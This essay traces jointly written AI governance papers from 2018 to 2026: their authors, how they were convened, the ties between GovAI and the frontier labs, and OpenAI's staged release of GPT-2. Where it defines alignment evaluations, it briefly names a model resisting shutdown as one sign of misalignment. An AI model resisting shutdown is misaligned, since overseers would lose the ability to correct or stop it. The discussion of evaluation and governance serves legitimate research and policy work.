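# Position papers on AI governance written jointly by AI labs and academics, from 2018 to 2026

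## What are these papers, and who writes them?

Since 2018, employees of AI companies have written papers on AI governance with university researchers, think-tank analysts and charity staff. AI governance means the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. The papers recommend steps such as outside audits of AI developers, tests for dangerous abilities before a company releases a model, and legal duties for the companies that train the largest models. Some authors work for the companies that would have to take those steps, so they know a good deal about what is feasible, but readers also have reason to ask whose interests the recommendations serve.

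Four papers form the core of this literature. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed how criminals, governments and others could use AI to threaten people's security. Ten of its authors also co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which proposed mechanisms for outsiders to check what developers claim about their systems. The other two papers came after OpenAI's ChatGPT had made AI a political subject. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) urged developers to test their models for the ability and tendency to cause very large harms, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered how governments might regulate the most capable models.

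| Date | Paper | Authors | Lead institutions | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Brundage and colleagues | 26 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford; Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | How attackers could use AI, and how to prevent it |
| April 2020 | Brundage and colleagues | 59 | OpenAI; Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge; Mila, Montreal | Ten mechanisms for checking developers' claims |
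| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | 21 | Google DeepMind | Testing models for extreme risks |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | 24 | Centre for the Governance of AI; Brookings Institution | Standards, reporting duties and enforcement for the most capable models |

"Lead" in the table means the institutions of the corresponding authors or, for the May 2023 paper, of the first author.

### The participants

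Some authors worked at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These labs included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. The university authors often came from small research centres interested in catastrophic risk, especially the Oxford and Cambridge centres in the table. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as part of the Oxford centre and had become a separate research organisation by 2023.

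Think tanks supplied people who knew how governments work. The Center for a New American Security, which studies defence policy in Washington, had authors on three of the four papers, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London had one on each of the 2023 papers. Charities and other non-profits also took part, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and the Partnership on AI, which companies and civil society groups run together. One author, Helen Toner, signed in 2018 as an employee of a grant-maker, the Open Philanthropy Project. A few authors fit none of these groups, including two lawyers from the firm Akin Gump on the regulation paper and two employees of Endgame, a cybersecurity company, on the malicious-use report.

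### What kind of document this is

A position paper argues for a policy or a practice and does not mainly report an experiment. The four core papers call themselves "reports", a "paper" or a "white paper", but all four fit that description. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, invited position papers for its 2026 meeting that argue for "a viewpoint or perspective about what should be done", while its other papers generally report advances that researchers have already made. It asks for a central claim that can be summarised in fewer than three sentences, and it encourages authors to answer their opponents. ICML, another large conference, also encourages a "Call to Action" that says who should take which steps. The 2020 report does this in its ten recommendations, each of which names an actor. For example, it recommends that AI labs measure the computing power behind a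 project and that government funding bodies pay for academics' computing.

In other respects the four papers are very different from conference submissions. The 2018 report ran to about a hundred pages, according to Cussins (2018) in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, while NeurIPS allows nine. NeurIPS also hides authors' names so that reviewers judge the argument alone, whereas much of a joint governance paper's authority comes from who signed it and where they work.

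A conference can send a position paper to peer reviewers, as it would a study, but they have to judge whether the reasoning holds and whether the paper deals fairly with objections, rather than whether data support a result. The four core papers all appeared on arXiv, the open archive where computer scientists post their work, before it required peer review for papers of this kind. That changed in October 2025, when arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would take position papers and literature reviews only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. The Decoder, a news site, attributed the change to a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated. A coalition that wanted to post a similar paper there today might therefore have to wait for a journal or conference to accept it, which would be a problem if it hoped to publish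 during a legislative debate.

An open letter is much shorter than a joint paper and requires less of the people who sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) is a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. People who sign a letter accept the whole of a finished text. A joint paper's authors help write it, but notes in two of the four core papers warn that an author may not endorse everything in the paper.

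A company policy differs from all of these because the company has committed to act on it. Frontier labs now publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff retrained the model to test whether an attacker could push it to the framework's "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. The 2020 report created no such obligation, although OpenAI staff had helped to lead it. When OpenAI announced the report, it said only that it would be looking to adopt several of the mechanisms in the future.

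### The vocabulary

These papers carefully define several terms used in the later debate. Brundage and colleagues (2020) defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose truth people can assess with evidence and arguments. A company's statement of how much compute it used for a project qualifies, at least if somebody can inspect the records, but a promise to take safety seriously does not. (Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations.) In a third-party audit, an outside body inspects such records with access to information that the developer keeps from the public. Red teaming is a structured attempt to find a system's flaws by acting as an attacker.

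Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to run two kinds of evaluation on their models. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model is able to do something that could cause extreme harm, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer networks. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to use its abilities for harm, and one sign of this is resistance to being shut down. A model might do badly on only one of the two tests.

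The papers do not all use "frontier" to mean the same thing. Shevlane and colleagues applied it loosely to models that come close to or exceed the average capabilities of the best existing models and that also differ from them in scale, design or mix of abilities. Two months later Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. They thought that no model then in use appeared to have such dangerous capabilities, and they conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Seven people signed both papers, so the difference does not come from two separate camps. One option that Anderljung and colleagues discussed for frontier models was licensing, which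 would require a developer to get a government's permission before training or releasing a model.

### Why insiders and outsiders sign together

An academic who wants to study the strongest models usually depends on the companies that own them. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that a developer's own researchers understand a model's design better than outsiders do and have deeper access to it than anyone using an API, the interface that lets outside software send a model requests. Lab staff, in turn, have trouble being believed, because outsiders have little reason to trust a company's account of itself. By 2020 many companies had published ethical principles for AI, and Brundage and colleagues (2020) noted that these had drawn accusations of "ethics washing" because outsiders could seldom check whether the companies followed them. An academic coauthor can offer independent scrutiny, though that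 does not solve the problem.

The same report shows what each side might gain from its recommendations. It opens with questions that different people could ask about AI development. An academic might ask how to do impartial research on large systems without industry's computing resources, and the report recommends more government funding for such resources. A developer might ask whether its competitors will follow good practice or cut corners. This second question matters a great deal to people who work on safety inside a company, because their employer loses ground if it spends months on testing and a rival does not. They therefore have a reason to favour checks that apply to everybody.

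Labs and academics also wrote together because nobody had all the knowledge needed. The workshop behind the 2018 report brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, and the report recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers.

Sceptics can explain the same behaviour as regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry bends regulation to its own benefit. A company whose employees help draft a standard may end up with one that it already meets and that a smaller competitor cannot afford to meet. Both explanations can be true of one paper, and even of one author. The affiliations on a title page give a first measure of how large a part company staff played, though they don't reveal motives.

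### Counting the company authors

Three of the 2018 report's 26 authors (12 percent), Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, gave OpenAI as their affiliation. Including the two from Endgame, which was not building general-purpose AI, would raise the company share to 19 percent. OpenAI still presented the work as its own, opening its announcement, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), by saying that "we" had co-authored a paper.

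Ten of the 59 authors on the 2020 report list OpenAI and five list Google, together about a quarter. The ten include Gillian Hadfield, who was also a professor at the University of Toronto. Jasmine Wang is not among them because she lists academic affiliations, but a footnote says she did part of the work while at OpenAI. OpenAI's total is therefore nine, ten or eleven, depending on how those two are counted.

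The number of lab staff on the evaluation paper is the same under any sensible counting rule. Thirteen of its 21 authors (62 percent) worked at labs, with ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. It is the only one of the four papers on which lab staff were a majority.

The counting rule matters most for the regulation paper, where a writer could defend counting either five of the 24 authors as lab authors (21 percent) or nine (38 percent). Five were plainly lab employees: Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage at OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho at Google DeepMind. Four others had looser ties. Hadfield again listed OpenAI, this time after three Toronto institutions. Yonadav Shavit gave Harvard as his affiliation but, according to a footnote, did the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI. Eric Horvitz worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor,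 and whether Microsoft counted as a frontier lab in 2023 is a matter of judgement. Sara Hooker worked at Cohere For AI, the non-profit research arm of Cohere, a company that trains language models.

A headcount also doesn't show differences in how much each author contributed. Anderljung and colleagues marked three people as significant contributors to the writing, research and direction of the paper. Two of them, Leung and O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. A second mark identifies three more who helped edit the paper and set its direction, including Barnhart of Google DeepMind. Lab employees made up a fifth of the list on the strict rule but half of the six people who led the work. The pattern is weaker in the 2020 report, where two of the five corresponding authors were at OpenAI and a third was Wang. Both corresponding authors in 2018 were at universities.

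The share of company authors therefore understates the labs' role in the 2020 and July 2023 papers. The four figures also do not form a trend. The highest and one of the lowest come from papers published two months apart, and the difference probably depends mostly on which institution organised the work.

### The people who recur

The four title pages list 130 names, which belong to 101 people. Twenty-two people appear on more than one paper and account for 51 of the names. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is the only person on all four papers. Five others are on three each.

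| Author | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | Cambridge | Cambridge | Cambridge (both papers) |
| Miles Brundage | Oxford; Arizona State | OpenAI | OpenAI (regulation) |
| Jack Clark | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic (evaluation) |
| Allan Dafoe | Oxford; Yale | Oxford | Google DeepMind (evaluation) |
| Jade Leung | – | Oxford | OpenAI (both papers) |
| Markus Anderljung | – | Oxford | GovAI (both papers) |

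Brundage, Dafoe and Leung first signed as members of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later as employees of a frontier lab. Sebastian Farquhar, who signed two of the papers, also moved from the institute to a lab, Google DeepMind. These moves make it harder to divide the authors into industry and academia. Three of the 26 people who signed the 2018 report worked at a frontier lab at the time. By the summer of 2023, another three, Brundage, Dafoe and Farquhar, had each signed a later paper as a lab employee.

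## How is such a paper made, and who convenes it?

Many of the choices that shape a joint paper come before the writing, including its theme, whom to invite to a workshop and who will write the first draft. Brundage and colleagues (2018) and Brundage and colleagues (2020) each described this process in an appendix. In both cases a small group held a workshop and wrote a draft, more people commented on it, and the final list of authors included many who had not attended the workshop. The two 2023 papers contain only short notes on how they came about, but both drew on workshops.

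### From workshop to draft

On 19 and 20 February 2017, Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The first day began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, mainly on risks that had received little attention. In the afternoon, the participants split into groups to discuss how people might use AI in attacks, and then how to defend against those attacks.

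A smaller group met on the second day. They agreed that somebody should produce a research agenda, and they voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable to help the writers decide what to focus on. Brundage and colleagues did not publish the tally or say who had stayed to vote. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and other specialists. The report appeared a year after the workshop.

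The organisers held the meeting under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not say who said it. This makes it easier for company staff to speak freely, but readers can't tell whether an idea came from a lab employee or an academic. The report's second appendix includes some of the discussion, without names. Many participants doubted that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended, was possible for modern AI systems. They also discussed security features for AI chips, such as one that would prevent people from copying a trained model off a chip unless they first deleted the original.

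Of the 36 people on the list of participants, 16 became authors. The other ten authors are not on the list. Seven participants worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft, but only the two from OpenAI, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, signed the report, so the title page leaves out some of the companies that took part in the discussion. The other five may have declined to sign, or they may not have done enough work on the report.

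The 2020 report began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Thirty-five people attended, ten of whom had also been in Oxford. The organisers started from a white paper on trust in AI development and invited experts on the topics it covered, such as auditing and secure hardware. Only 14 of the report's 59 authors attended. Three of the five corresponding authors, Jasmine Wang, Haydn Belfield and Gretchen Krueger, are not on the list of participants.

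Those five ran the writing. Specialists drafted the subsections on their own fields, and the group revised these heavily. After the first round, the five tried to recruit authors with expertise that the workshop had lacked, but gaps remained. They therefore narrowed the subject from trust in AI development in general to verifiable claims, partly on the advice of outside reviewers who had seen the draft. Brundage and colleagues wrote that they wanted to avoid overreach and "stay in our lane". This was sensible, but it meant that the choice of authors helped to determine the topic. A workshop with more labour organisers or civil rights lawyers might have led to a report on something else.

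According to the same appendix, fewer than a third of the workshop's participants were women, and none were members of trans or non-binary communities. There were too few people of colour, especially women of colour, considering how many had relevant expertise. The organisers also wished they had included more people with disabilities, more people from low-income communities, and a wider range of countries, religions and political views. These gaps matter for the content as well as for fairness, because the report is about what evidence people outside the labs need from developers, and many kinds of outsider had no part in the workshop.

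Brundage and colleagues disclosed that outside reviewers checked parts of their report for clarity and accuracy, but that no one formally peer reviewed the whole. They hoped this account would help others planning similar projects.

The 2023 papers also involved workshops. Shevlane and colleagues thanked the participants in two events held in February 2023, a virtual discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. Steven Adler, Anne le Roux and Jade Leung organised the workshop. Anderljung and colleagues held a workshop on a draft of the regulation paper. People usually have less influence over a paper's agenda when they comment on a draft than when they vote on what it should cover, so drafting before the workshop probably gave the lead authors more control than the order used in Oxford.

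### What a signature shows

A joint paper with dozens of authors has to deal with disagreement. One 2018 paper states that many disagreements remained among its authors. It also notes that workshop participants did not necessarily endorse every finding, but it includes no similar note about the authors.

Brundage and colleagues (2020) listed as authors people who had contributed substantive ideas or work, which could mean writing, research or reviewing one section. Some also contributed through the workshop or later discussions. According to a note on the title page, authorship does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report, except for the five corresponding authors. The appendix explains that, with so many authors and such a broad subject, it was difficult to ensure that everyone fully supported all of the content throughout the writing.

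Unlike the 2020 note, the one by Anderljung and colleagues makes no exception for the lead authors, so strictly speaking none of the 24 people has endorsed every claim. It also says that an author's name does not imply endorsement by their employer, which the 2020 note did not mention. Giving detailed feedback and taking part in the workshop on the draft both counted towards authorship. Shevlane and colleagues printed no such note on their title page or in their acknowledgements, so readers might assume that, as is usual, the coauthors stand behind the text.

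A signature on a paper that carries a disclaimer therefore shows that someone contributed and was willing to be publicly associated with the result. For a company employee, it probably also shows that the employer did not object strongly enough to prevent it. It does not show that the person agrees with any particular recommendation, so it would be wrong to cite the regulation paper as evidence that 24 experts support licensing, or that Google DeepMind and Microsoft do. In the 2020 report, readers can hold only the five corresponding authors to the whole text.

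Without the disclaimers, a large group would have to negotiate every sentence and might end up with very little worth saying. But the disclaimers also let a paper benefit from a long list of well-known names when nobody can tell which of those people support its most controversial proposals. Authors could reduce this problem by stating who endorses each recommendation, though this would lead to some awkward conversations before publication.

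### GovAI's part

GovAI is the organisation most closely connected with convening such papers. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI traces its origins to two earlier groups, one started at Yale in 2016 and the other at Oxford in 2017.

GovAI left Oxford partly because DeepMind had a senior role for Dafoe, and Oxford said that he could not hold it alongside his university post. GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on that post, so, as it explained at the time, it decided to become an independent non-profit. Its other reasons included lighter administration and the fact that most of its members already worked elsewhere. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, dates the change to June 2021. Dafoe remained a leader of the organisation after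 he joined DeepMind. Full legal independence took longer because the charity Effective Ventures sponsored GovAI for a time.

GovAI's role in the four core papers grew over time. It had no formal part in the 2018 report, although Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel, who later became its director, attended the Oxford workshop and signed the report. In 2020 Dafoe, Leung and Anderljung signed from the Future of Humanity Institute, which still housed GovAI, but other institutions led the project. By 2023 GovAI was much more involved. Garfinkel and Anderljung co-wrote the evaluation paper, and le Roux, who helped organise its February workshop, had been GovAI's operations manager when it relaunched as a non-profit.

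The regulation paper came closest to being a GovAI project. Anderljung was a corresponding author, and GovAI lists the paper among its own research. Five of the paper's six leaders appear in GovAI's relaunch announcement: Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and Anton Korinek as staff, and Leung and Cullen O'Keefe as affiliates. The exception is Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In total, nine of the paper's 24 authors were listed as GovAI staff or affiliates at the relaunch. But GovAI was not the only convenor, since Anderljung and colleagues credited all six leaders with convening, including the three lab employees.

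GovAI has since become much larger. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it moved its UK office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and grew from about 30 full-time staff to 40 during the year. It still convenes people from different sectors. In February 2025, for example, it held a closed reception in Paris, again under the Chatham House rule, on how third parties could improve labs' safety frameworks. Its researchers also gave frontier AI companies feedback on those frameworks, and Anderljung helped draw up the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

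GovAI's fellowships may have more influence than its papers. Fellows spend three months on a supervised project and meet people who work in the field. GovAI ran three cohorts in 2025, including its first in Washington, and received 18,000 applications, up from 9,700 the year before. Its annual report gives two figures for the number of fellows, 74 and 81. About 60 percent of alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Members of the 2025 cohorts went to organizations including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

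For 2026, GovAI planned to host about 100 fellows and added an "Applied Track" for people who want to do something other than research. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* page says that the AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed some of the projects for that summer. By November, GovAI was also offering one-year salaried posts to people who wanted to start organisations in AI governance and safety.

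### From the institutes to the labs

Others besides Brundage, Dafoe, Leung and Farquhar joined labs. The table lists eight people who moved from a research institute or charity to a frontier lab by mid-2023. The dates come from title pages, workshop lists and GovAI's announcements, so most are ranges.

| Person | Earlier post | Lab | When the move took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Page | Centre for Effective Altruism | OpenAI | February 2017 to February 2018 |
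| Amanda Askell | Centre for Effective Altruism | OpenAI | February 2017 to April 2020 |
| Miles Brundage | Future of Humanity Institute | OpenAI | February 2018 to April 2020 |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Future of Humanity Institute | Google DeepMind | February 2018 to May 2023 |
| Jade Leung | Future of Humanity Institute | OpenAI | April 2020 to May 2023 |
| Allan Dafoe | Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI | DeepMind | 2021 |
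| Toby Shevlane | Future of Humanity Institute | Google DeepMind | 2021 to May 2023 |
| Joslyn Barnhart | GovAI | Google DeepMind | 2021 to July 2023 |

The earlier employers were also close to one another. When GovAI relaunched, its offices were in the same Oxford building as the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. Shevlane was then about to join GovAI as a research fellow. By May 2023 he was the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on evaluations, and Dafoe was the last author.

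### Neutral convenor or single network?

There is a good case for having a non-profit like GovAI run these projects. Frontier labs compete, and one may be reluctant to join a project that a rival controls. A non-profit can invite staff from several labs, along with academics who would hesitate to write a company's policy paper. It can also keep the work going when a company loses interest.

The convenor needs some independence for this to work, and GovAI adopted rules to protect its own. GovAI said in its *conflict of interest* statement, written while Effective Ventures still sponsored it, that it did not accept donations from for-profit organisations. Its money came from philanthropic funders and individual donors. Garfinkel, as director, had the final say on most decisions. Staff and affiliates would have to withdraw from decisions in which they had a moderate or strong conflict of interest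 and, if the conflict was strong, also keep their opinions to themselves.

These rules followed a public objection. When GovAI announced that it was leaving Oxford, a commenter on the EA Forum argued that having a DeepMind employee as co-leader would give it a severe conflict of interest over anything it did, or avoided doing, about the regulation of AI companies. The commenter noted that regulation could affect the share price of Alphabet, which owned DeepMind. GovAI replied that it had not yet settled how to manage such conflicts. It aimed for a board without a majority from industry, academia or the policy world, and it expected people to step aside in clear cases, such as a ranking of how responsibly different labs behaved. It also said its policy work had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation.

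Two years later, GovAI staff helped lead a paper arguing that self-regulation would probably not be enough and that governments would need to intervene. This is some evidence against the worry that GovAI would avoid the subject to please DeepMind, but it does not show whether lab employees influenced the kind of intervention the paper favoured.

Recusal also works better for a single decision than for a long collaboration. A DeepMind employee can leave the room while GovAI ranks the labs, but choosing a theme, a guest list and a drafting team takes months. It isn't clear whether or how GovAI applied its rule to joint papers. Leung and O'Keefe, OpenAI employees whom GovAI had listed as affiliates, set the direction of a paper about regulating companies like OpenAI, which a strict reading of the rule would have prevented.

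The evidence for a single network is therefore strong. The same people met at successive workshops, passed through the same few institutes and then followed each other's agendas in their papers while working for different employers. This does not prove that the labs controlled the results. Dafoe and Brundage worked on AI governance before they joined a lab, and they may have brought the institutes' concerns into the companies rather than the reverse. But these ties make a range of affiliations on a title page weaker evidence of broad agreement. If an OpenAI employee, a Google DeepMind employee and a GovAI researcher have all worked with GovAI, their agreement about regulation counts for less than three independent judgements would.

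## What did the 2018 report on malicious use of AI recommend, and what followed?

Brundage and colleagues asked in their 2018 report how people might use AI to deliberately harm others, and what researchers and governments could do about it. They considered only technology that existed, at least as a research demonstration, or seemed plausible within five years. A year later, OpenAI, where Brundage by then worked, withheld a language model for fear of misuse.

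### How AI changes attacks

The argument starts from general properties of AI systems. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and extra computers or copies let it do the task many more times. It may also do the task better than any human. An attacker who uses AI can stay anonymous and far from the victim. Software and research findings spread quickly, so attackers can get them. AI systems also have weaknesses. For example, changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign can make a self-driving car misread it.

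Brundage and colleagues concluded that, without better defences, AI would expand existing threats. Their main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for one victim. This works better than sending everyone the same email, but it takes skilled labour, so attackers have to choose between a few good messages and many poor ones. Automation would make it easier to send many good messages, and the attacker might not need to speak the victim's language.

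*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also predicted new threats, such as imitations of a particular person's voice and swarms of drones too large for a human team to steer. It predicted that the typical attack would become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

The report applies this argument to digital, physical and political security. On digital security, the authors cited researchers at the company ZeroFox whose system wrote tailored tweets and got many people to click on a link. The authors knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. In one of their physical scenarios, a cleaning robot slips into a government ministry, recognises the finance minister and detonates a bomb. Their political concerns included automated surveillance of dissidents and fabricated videos of politicians. While they were writing,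 people on Reddit began to share "deepfakes", at first mostly pornographic videos with somebody else's face swapped in. The authors added these as an early sign that video might stop being good evidence.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* did not predict whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run, but it argued that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

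### What the authors recommended

The report had four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and researchers should take seriously that AI is "dual-use", meaning that people can use it for good or harm. For example, researchers could choose different projects or warn anyone a foreseeable misuse would affect. The other two recommendations were to borrow good practices from fields such as computer security and to bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

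The authors then listed four priorities for further research.

| Priority area | Examples of what to study |
|---|---|
| Learning from cybersecurity | Red teaming, confidential reporting of flaws, secure hardware |
| Different models of openness | Risk assessment before publication, central access, selective sharing |
| A culture of responsibility | Ethics education, standards, protection for whistleblowers |
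| Technological and policy solutions | Privacy protection, monitoring of computing hardware, new laws |

These recommendations were not very demanding. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* aimed to draw attention to possible measures, and it avoided specific proposals that might not be viable. It also asked policymakers not to impede research unless the benefits were proportionate, which was reasonable but also convenient for its writers, many of whom were researchers.

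### Three ways to be less open

The report's discussion of openness had the clearest connection to what OpenAI did later. Machine-learning researchers normally publish their results, often with code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication for security reasons, and suggested several arrangements to investigate.

In a pre-publication risk assessment, researchers consider what could happen if a new capability became widely available, then decide how much to publish. They can publish a vague description, an outline of the algorithm, or the full code with a trained model and a tutorial. Each option makes the work easier to reproduce than the one before, for attackers and for everyone else. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested that software for imitating a chosen person's voice might be too risky to publish in full, although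 security researchers could benefit from having it.

The report suggested central access licensing, under which customers use a model through a provider without holding a copy. The provider can limit how fast they use it, prohibit harmful uses in its terms and take legal action against people who break them. Companies already sold image recognition this way. The report identified several weaknesses: a customer might reconstruct the model from its answers, well-meaning researchers could not study how it worked, and the provider would gain power. Some people at the 2017 workshop thought that concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. The report covered only deliberate attacks, so the most serious drawback of central access licensing might lie outside its scope.

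Selective sharing would give dangerous capabilities only to a group of organisations that met certain criteria, such as having good security or accepting random inspections. Companies already exchange information about cyberattacks through similar groups. If the members found that wider release would do no harm, they would publish.

A note in the margin warns that concerns about misuse should not become an excuse for more secrecy than necessary, for instance "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". It adds that anyone who becomes less open should say so openly and explain why in public, so that others can judge their reasons. When OpenAI announced the report, it mentioned risk assessment and selective sharing as potential solutions but left out central access, which became OpenAI's business model two years later.

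### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. GPT-2 could continue a passage coherently for a page or more, although it usually took a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated phishing. Because of these risks, the company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

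In May, OpenAI said it would release larger versions in stages, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its original stance. The February version had 124 million parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Before then, it shared the full model with four research organisations, which is close to the selective sharing the 2018 report had suggested.

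Some of the partners' findings were worrying. OpenAI reported in August that, in research at Cornell University, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had helped to select the samples, as a propagandist probably would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. But when OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while acknowledging that it could not know about every threat.

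The delay gave the partners time for this work, but other groups soon had similar technology. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November, others had released larger language models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give future developers a complete test case. OpenAI's approach had some influence on other developers. Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar approaches, although no law required them to.

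### The researchers' objections

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the decision. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at Nvidia, argued that it would do little to stop malicious people from reproducing GPT-2 but would hurt students and academics with few resources. François Chollet, the founder of the Keras software library, was among those who considered it a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat.

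Others thought that GPT-2 was too ordinary to justify special treatment. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane quotes one researcher who joked "So it's dangerous now" about a model that was only 0.8 points better than the previous record on a standard test of word prediction. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* pointed to a much larger gain on a different test, in which a model has to follow a long passage to guess a word. GPT-2 scored 8.6 on this test, where lower is better, compared with 99 for the previous best model and about 1 or 2 for humans. The two results are compatible because GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an existing model but was much better at keeping track of a long text.

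The quarrel was partly about credit. Shevlane found that academics already resented how well company labs marketed their papers. When OpenAI said that GPT-2 was unusually dangerous, many of them took it as a claim that the model was unusually good. Even a sincere lab faces this problem when it warns people about its own work.

Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, was undecided. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that reproducing the model would cost roughly $100,000. A foreign government that wanted to influence an election could afford this, but many of the people who might build defences could not. Still, Howard saw some value in a delay, because security researchers who find a software flaw usually give others time to prepare before publishing the details. I would add that, unlike a software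 flaw, readers' belief in a fake article cannot be fixed with a patch, which matters if the comparison is to guide policy.

### GPT-3 and paid access

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API. This closely resembled the central access that the 2018 report had described. OpenAI reviewed customers' applications before they went live and could cut off anyone who used the service for harassment, spam or deception.

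OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing GPT-3. The first was that sales would help to pay for its research. The others were that the models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run, and that OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access. In September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had also agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

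The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted the sale with OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold its text generator for fear of misuse. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because API customers could use the model but did not receive a copy. But outside researchers needed OpenAI's permission for access. Tens of thousands of people applied to its academic access programme, which started with very few participants.

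OpenAI had been open about its commercial motive, as the 2018 report asked. But the report's warning is still hard to apply, because outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have published GPT-3 if it could not have made money by selling access. The same difficulty arose in 2023 with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which withheld the model's size, hardware and training method. As VentureBeat noted, the GPT-4 report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" together. Readers therefore could not tell which details were dangerous and which were only useful to competitors.

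Central access also works only if other people can't easily get an equivalent model. Brundage and colleagues had raised this as an open question. Within two years of GPT-3's release, Facebook's parent company, Meta, released an open alternative, OPT-175B (Giansiracusa, *In the Name of Openness*, May 2022).

### Did the report cause these decisions?

Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the 2018 report and the GPT-2 announcement, which had seven authors. Two of the report's other authors, Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, commented on drafts of the announcement. Howard described Brundage as heavily involved in the GPT-2 decision.

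However, Shevlane found that some people at OpenAI were already thinking about the problems of open publication when the report came out. Soon afterwards, OpenAI adopted a charter in which it said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Employees then became alarmed when they tried GPT-2 and it wrote plausible fake news about Brexit and Miley Cyrus. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people advising against a release before the November 2018 US elections.

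Cameron also said the decision was partly symbolic. OpenAI wanted to start changing publication norms before models became more dangerous. It was also watching Google, which published a blog post in January 2019 that mentioned generating "realistic, long articles" as a possible application of its research. Cameron and others expected Google to release such work in the normal way, and they wanted to frame the issue first. They had reason to defend what they did, but their admission that the decision was partly symbolic makes their recollections more believable.

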